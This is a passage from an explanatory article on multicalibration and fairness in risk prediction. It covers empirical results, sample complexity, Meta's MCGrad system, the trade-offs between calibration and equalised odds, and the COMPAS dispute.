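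The original algorithm has the same result in every row, probably because the best setting reserved all the training data for the multicalibration step, so the starting model no longer mattered. That would also explain why the neural network's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 83.5%.

For well-calibrated models, the gains were at most 0.01 on three of the other sets of records, but 0.03 to 0.07 on mortgage applications. Results were better on images and text, where the original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments. In the best case, a model that looks for cancer in images of lymph nodes, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. For a model that detects toxic comments, it fell from 0.06 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it further, to 0.032.

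These results may understate what multicalibration can do for small groups. Hansen and colleagues included groups as small as 0.5% of a data set, which is about 50 people in the medical spending data, with its roughly 10,000 records. With an event rate of 15%, even a perfectly calibrated group of 50 would show an average absolute error of about 0.04 by chance. Part of the 0.08 error left after ordinary training could therefore be noise that no algorithm can remove.

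How each team obtained its models helps explain why Hansen and colleagues' results differ from those of Barda and colleagues. Hansen and colleagues trained their models on the same population they tested them on, and defined their groups mostly by characteristics in the data. Barda and colleagues took two published formulas with few inputs and applied them to a different country. A hospital that buys a risk score is also applying a model developed elsewhere, and has much more to gain from correcting it for many groups than a hospital that trains a model on its own patients.

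Hansen and colleagues recommend trying standard recalibration first and then checking the worst group's error. This is sensible for a model trained on local data. It can't be enough for a model like the one in the running example, which gives everybody 10%, because isotonic regression would give members of A and B the same corrected risk.

### Data and small cells

The stopping argument guarantees that the Brier score falls among the people whose outcomes the algorithm uses, but it falls for new patients only if each cell's error is real and not due to chance. Suppose the true and predicted risks are both 10% in a cell of 50 people. With a tolerance of 5 points, chance will trigger a shift about 23% of the time, and each of these shifts makes the predictions worse for new patients. Across 1,000 separate cells of this size, there would be about 230 needless shifts. With 5,000 people in a cell,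 chance would almost never produce an error of 5 points.

The usual safeguard is to run multicalibration on data that was not used for training. When Hansen and colleagues reused the training data, multicalibration usually gave no benefit or did harm, and on credit card data it raised the worst group's error by 0.05 to 0.1 for many models. But holding data back leaves less for training. For a neural network on the mortgage data, the worst group's error was lowest with 40% of the data held back, while accuracy was highest with 10%. Holding back 40% instead of 10% lowered accuracy by about 2%.

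Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a different safeguard, because their algorithm chooses each cell based on earlier results and so can gradually overfit the sample. The algorithm checks its current average for a cell against the data and receives a new figure only if that average is clearly wrong. Random noise in the answers limits how much it can learn about individual people.

Theorists have recently settled how much data multicalibration needs in the worst case. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) compares how the amount of data required grows as the tolerated error, ε, shrinks, leaving out slowly growing factors.

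| Target | Data needed grow with | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration over the whole population | 1/ε² | 4 times the data |
| Multicalibration, original algorithm | 1/ε⁷ | 128 times |
| Multicalibration, algorithms from 2022 and 2023 | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times |
| Multicalibration, best possible | 1/ε³ | 8 times |

The 1/ε³ limit applies when the number of groups grows as the tolerance shrinks. For a short, fixed list of groups, the growth returns to 1/ε², because an analyst can predict the observed rate in each combination of groups. Even ten overlapping groups, though, can produce up to 1,024 combinations.

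The measure behind these rates multiplies each group's ECE by the group's share of the population, so it allows larger errors in small groups. With an ε of 1 point, a group that makes up 2% of the population could have an ECE of 50 points. Limiting that group's ECE to 1 point would require an ε of 0.02 points.

Bins add to the problem, because errors can cancel within wide bins and narrow bins make the cells even smaller. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) identifies the repeated rounding of predictions into bins as one reason the algorithms are hard to use in practice.

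### Multicalibration in production

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a multicalibration algorithm that Meta, the owner of Facebook, uses on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions a second. According to the paper, companies had been slow to adopt multicalibration because somebody had to define every group by hand, the algorithms were too slow for large data sets, and they could make a model worse.

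MCGrad needs only a list of characteristics, such as age and country. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The original model's prediction is one of the inputs, so a tree can split people by both age and predicted risk. A branch such as "over 60, with a prediction between 10% and 15%" serves as a cell, and fitting the trees determines which cells are used. Because the corrections change the predictions, MCGrad repeats the process with the new predictions as inputs.

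In live comparisons, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling, the standard recalibration method, which fits two numbers, on 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 models on another internal system, it lowered ECE for 86.0% and improved log loss (the quantity that logistic regression minimises) for 88.7%. Both metrics were measured over everyone together, so the error by race, sex or age could have fallen by more or less than the overall error.

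MCGrad limits overfitting in two ways. It holds out some of the data and stops when another round would raise the loss on that data. If the first round would raise it, MCGrad leaves the original model unchanged. It also splits off a branch only if the sum of p × (1 − p) over the branch's members is large enough, where p is the predicted risk. Without this rule, a tree could isolate a few low-risk people who happened to have no events and lower their predicted risk to almost zero.

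The second safeguard makes small groups with low predictions the hardest to correct. If the minimum sum were 20, a branch would need about 80 people at a predicted risk of 50%, but about 2,000 at 1%. A minority group of 500 people with a predicted risk of 1% and an actual risk of 3% would be too small for its own branch.

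## Is a model fair once every group is calibrated?

Once a model is calibrated for every group, a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to an actual rate of 10% in each group. This matters when a decision depends on a risk threshold. But the model may still make more errors for one group than another, and it may leave out information that would distinguish a group's high-risk members from the rest.

### One threshold or two

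In the running example, a model predicts a 10% risk for all 10,000 people, while the actual risk is 8.75% in group A and 15% in group B. Suppose doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is at least 12%. They treat nobody, including the 2,000 people in group B, whose actual risk is above the threshold. After the model is calibrated for each group, they treat everybody in B and nobody in A.

Of the 2,000 people they now treat, 300 would have had the event and 1,700 would not, which is 5.7 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. A threshold of 12% accepts up to 7.3, so the treatment is worthwhile. Net benefit expresses this as one number, with t as the threshold:

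net benefit = necessary treatments − unnecessary treatments × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here that is 300 − 1,700 × 0.136, or about 68. The correction is worth as much as finding 68 people who need treatment and treating no one unnecessarily.

When a model gives many different predictions, as most do, a calibration error works like a separate threshold for each group. If the model's log-odds are 0.46 too low for everyone in B, a member of B reaches a predicted risk of 12% only at an actual risk of 17.8%. If they are 0.15 too high for everyone in A, a member of A reaches it at 10.5%. The doctors think they are applying one rule, but members of B need a much higher actual risk to qualify.

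Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) show in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* that when a model is calibrated in every group, the same threshold gives each group the most net benefit it can get from that model. This assumes that the benefit of a necessary treatment and the harm of an unnecessary one are the same in every group.

A model can rank the patients in a group well by risk and still lead to poor treatment decisions, because errors near the treatment threshold matter more than errors far from it. *Investigating Real-world Consequences of Biases in Commonly Used Clinical Calculators* (2023) tested a points score for stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat, using records from Stanford's hospitals. The score was better at ranking risk among Hispanic patients than within any other racial group. But under a 2014 guideline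 that recommended blood thinners from 2 points, 3.3% of the Hispanic patients below the cut-off had a stroke, the highest rate of any racial group. Strokes were unusually common among Hispanic patients with 1 point.

A newer guideline raised the cut-off for women to 3 points, and the stroke rate among untreated Hispanic patients fell to 1.8%, the lowest of any racial group. The rate fell because the untreated group now included more women at low risk. The new rule only withdrew treatment from some women, so everyone who had a stroke below the old cut-off is also below the new one. The paper is therefore too generous in describing the disparity as vanishing.

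### Group recalibration against equalised odds

Many researchers judge a model's fairness by its error rates. The false positive rate is the share of people without the event whom the model labels high-risk, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the event whom it labels low-risk. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed that both rates be the same in every group, a condition they call equalised odds.

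In the running example, correcting the model's calibration breaks equalised odds. Before the correction, doctors treat nobody, so both groups have a false positive rate of 0% and a false negative rate of 100%, and the model satisfies equalised odds exactly. After the correction, doctors treat everyone in group B and nobody in group A. The false positive rate is then 100% in B and 0% in A, and the false negative rate is 0% in B and 100% in A, so the gap in both error rates is as large as it can be.

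Some of Pfohl's collaborators had earlier compared the two approaches using data on 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 from six long-running US heart studies. They used the risk thresholds of the statin guideline then in force, 7.5% and 20%. They trained an ordinary logistic regression, recalibrated it separately for Black women, Black men, other women and other men, and also trained versions with a penalty for unequal error rates. The table shows the calibration error, in percentage points, among people whose predicted risk was at each threshold, with all four groups combined.

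| Model | At a predicted risk of 7.5% | At a predicted risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −1.2 (−1.9 to −0.6) | −0.6 (−2.3 to +1.3) |
| Recalibrated by group | +0.1 (−0.6 to +0.7) | 0 (−1.6 to +1.9) |
| Penalty for unequal error rates | −3.3 (−4.7 to −2.5) | +23.6 (+12.9 to +33.5) |

The penalty brought the groups' false positive rates closer together. At the 7.5% threshold, the standard deviation of these rates fell from 9.4 to 5.4 points, and the model ranked patients almost as well as before. But patients with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of about 44%, so a doctor who followed the guideline with these scores would reserve high-intensity statins for people at more than twice the intended risk.

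Recalibration improved calibration at 7.5% in every group, but the false negative rates moved further apart. At 20%, it turned an overestimate of 3.3 points for Black men into an underestimate of 7.1, with an interval from −0.8 to +19.6. The recalibration data included only 2,562 people across the four groups, and few had a high predicted risk, so the underestimate probably reflects the small-sample problem that partial pooling is meant to reduce.

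Pfohl and colleagues then used a large database of US insurance claims to compare ordinary training on everybody with separate models for each group, worst-group training, and penalties for differences between groups in ranking, loss or error rates. No alternative consistently gave the groups more net benefit than ordinary training. Any slight improvements came from better calibration near the threshold. Once the researchers adjusted the thresholds to allow for each model's miscalibration, no method beat ordinary training for any group.

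A light penalty for unequal error rates did little harm and even improved calibration, because the model trained without it had overestimated risk somewhat. A heavy penalty pulled predictions towards the overall event rate, so the model overestimated risk for healthier patients and underestimated it for sicker ones, and net benefit fell in every group. Adjusting the thresholds recovered most of the loss, but the groups' error rates then differed at least as much as they had without the penalty.

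### Why both conditions cannot hold

No better training method can remove this conflict. Call a group's base rate p. Let m1 be the average score of the members who have the event, and m0 the average score of those who do not. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, so

p = p × m1 + (1 − p) × m0

which rearranges to

m0 = p × (1 − m1 + m0)

Suppose two groups share the same m1 and the same m0 but have different base rates. The left side is equal for both groups, so the right side must be too, and with two different values of p that is possible only if the bracket is zero. Then m0 is 0 and m1 is 1, so everyone who has the event receives a score of 100% and everyone else a score of 0. When base rates differ, only perfect prediction meets all three conditions.

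Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this result and showed that the only other exception is equal base rates. They also showed that a score that comes close to meeting all three conditions must come close to one of the two exceptions. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including a judge's own estimates. The proof uses calibration only to determine each group's average score, so even mean calibration, the weakest level, is enough to produce the conflict.

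Suppose the base rate is 8.75% in group A and 15% in group B, and people who go on to have the event have an average score of 30% in both groups. People who stay well must then have an average score of 6.7% in A and 12.4% in B.

The same thing happens when a score becomes a yes-or-no label. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writes the relationship as

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

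The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled high-risk who have the event. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their false positive rates (FPR) and false negative rates (FNR) cannot both match.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial score from 1 to 10 that US courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica counted scores of 5 and above as high-risk and compared them with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) gives the figures.

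| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled high-risk among those not arrested again | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Labelled low-risk among those arrested again | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica called the score biased against Black defendants. The company that sells it replied that Black and White defendants with the same score were about equally likely to be arrested again. Both descriptions were accurate. By Chouldechova's formula, if the predictive value and the false negative rate were the same for both groups, the difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants.

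Chouldechova found the gap even among defendants with few or no earlier arrests. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. After adjustment for age, sex, earlier arrests and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

COMPAS is much less well calibrated by sex. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) shows that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men with that score. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who reads the score the same way for both sexes will therefore detain some women who are less likely to reoffend than men the judge releases.

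In this dispute, "calibrated" usually means only that people with the same score have the same event rate, whatever their group. Pfohl and colleagues call this condition sufficiency. It is weaker than requiring the score to equal the event rate. A model that gave everyone a score of half their true risk would satisfy sufficiency, and so would one that ranked everyone in reverse order of risk.

### Calibrated scores that ignore what matters

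Even in the stricter sense, a model can be calibrated for every group and still be useless for ranking the people within a group, because it can meet that standard by giving each person the group's average risk.

In the running example, doctors with a 12% threshold now treat all of group B, including the 1,000 members under 60, whose risk is only 5%. If the model also used age, doctors would treat only the 1,000 older members, 250 of whom would have had the event. The net benefit would be 148 instead of 68. Both versions of the model are perfectly calibrated for A and for B, so a calibration audit by group would give them the same result.

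A lender could exploit this by scoring everyone in a community at the community's average chance of repaying, as in the earlier example. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that the lender need not use race at all. If Black applicants tend to live in postcodes where defaults are common, and Black and White applicants in the same postcode default at similar rates, scores based on postcode alone are calibrated by race but let the lender refuse nearly every Black applicant. The same method can also favour a group. If White defendants' average risk is below the threshold for detention, scoring each of them at that average keeps all of them out of jail.

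A developer who has worse data on one group can produce the same pattern unintentionally. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) points out that a calibrated predictor may contain no information about the differences within one group, and that a shared threshold can then disadvantage that group. Calibrating for more groups, as multicalibration does, reduces this problem, but only for differences captured by recorded facts. An auditor should at least report the AUC within each group alongside its calibration error, although AUC also depends on how varied the group is.

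### The case for equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues argue that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whatever group they belong to. When a lender has poor data on a minority, it makes more mistakes about people in that group, and they usually bear the consequences. If the law required equal error rates, the lender would lose money until it predicted equally well for everyone, which would give it a reason to collect better data. A perfect predictor always meets the equal-error requirement, but it can fail a rule that demands equal approval rates.

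A related argument is about what people deserve. Kleinberg and colleagues, who do not take sides, note that healthy or law-abiding members of the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

Chouldechova calculates how a gap in false positive rates affects punishment when a high score brings a harsher penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups equals the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the harsh and lenient penalties. With the Broward County rates, if a high-risk label meant 12 months in prison and a low-risk one meant none, Black defendants who would not be arrested again would serve about 2.6 months more on average than White ones. A 2016 version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* concludes that balanced error rates are sometimes desirable even though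 the predictions will then be biased for some groups. It adds that balancing error rates overall does not guarantee balance among people with similar criminal records, so someone still has to choose which groups to balance.

### The case for accurate risks and one threshold

Long, by contrast, argues that calibration is necessary for fairness, while equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient. In Long's view, any decision under uncertainty exposes people to the risk of a mistake, and a fair procedure weighs each person's interests properly by setting the right threshold. Without calibration, the same threshold means different things for different groups. To equalise false positive rates, a court using calibrated scores would have to detain some White defendants while releasing Black defendants with the same risk. If a high score brought a cash payment instead of detention,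 equal false positive rates would require Black defendants to reach a higher score than White defendants to get the money.

In a diabetes example from Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, doctors use a model that includes race and screen every patient with a risk of at least 1.5%. They would fail to screen 1.7% of White patients who have diabetes but fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients who have it. To make both rates 0.7%, they would have to screen White patients with a risk of at least 0.9% but Asian patients only if their risk was at least 2.5%. Some White patients would then get a test that does them more harm than good, and Asian patients with a risk of 2% would not get a test they need.

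Corbett-Davies and Goel add that a group's error rate depends on everyone in the group, including people far from the threshold, so it can change even if the court treats no one differently. Suppose the Broward County police arrested another 500 Black people for minor drug offences, and all of them got low scores and were not arrested again. The false positive rate for Black defendants would fall from 45% to 35%, even though the extra arrests would help nobody.

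A model can also equalise false positive rates by becoming less accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated each Broward County defendant's risk of a violent offence, then blurred the estimates for Black defendants by averaging low-risk people with high-risk ones. At a detention threshold of 25%, the false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants fell from 0.76 to 0.57, little better than chance. This weakens the argument from incentives, since a careless developer could meet the requirement by discarding information. It is less of a problem for full equalised odds, because blurring the scores would also change the false negative rate.

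They do not think calibration is what makes a score fair, either. They propose estimating each person's risk as accurately as the data allow and treating people with similar risks alike, which usually produces calibrated scores as a by-product.

For statins and diabetes screening, the case for one threshold seems convincing, because the same patient gets the benefit and bears the harm of treatment. Equal error rates would mean giving some patients a treatment that is bad for them. The case is harder to make for detention, because the defendant bears the harm and other people benefit. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that most victims of violent crime know the offender, so a defendant's own community gains most from detention. That holds for the community, but does little for a defendant whom the court jailed unnecessarily. They also accept that thresholds might differ between groups if detention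 does more damage in one than in another.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, takes a position between the two camps. Hellman argues that calibration is the wrong kind of measure for fairness because it concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness is mostly about what the judge then does. Hellman considers error rates more relevant. On this view, a difference between groups in the balance of false positives and false negatives does not prove unfairness, but it is a reason to suspect it, because the data may be biased or the score may compound an earlier injustice. This is a sensible way to use error rates in an audit, since a gap would prompt auditors to question the recorded outcomes, which calibration takes as given.

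### When there is not enough to go round

The argument for a single threshold also assumes that everyone above it can be treated. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a clinic with a fixed number of places may have to set a higher threshold than it would like, and that the groups may then lose different amounts of benefit even if the model is calibrated for all of them.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulate a city that has money for a limited number of free rides to court, where people who miss their hearing may go to jail. Black residents live further from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. Spending the money to get as many people as possible to court produces 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half of the rides produces 710. The simulation assumes that the city knows exactly how likely each person is to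 appear without a ride, so better predictions would not help it decide whether the more even split is worth 20 more missed hearings.
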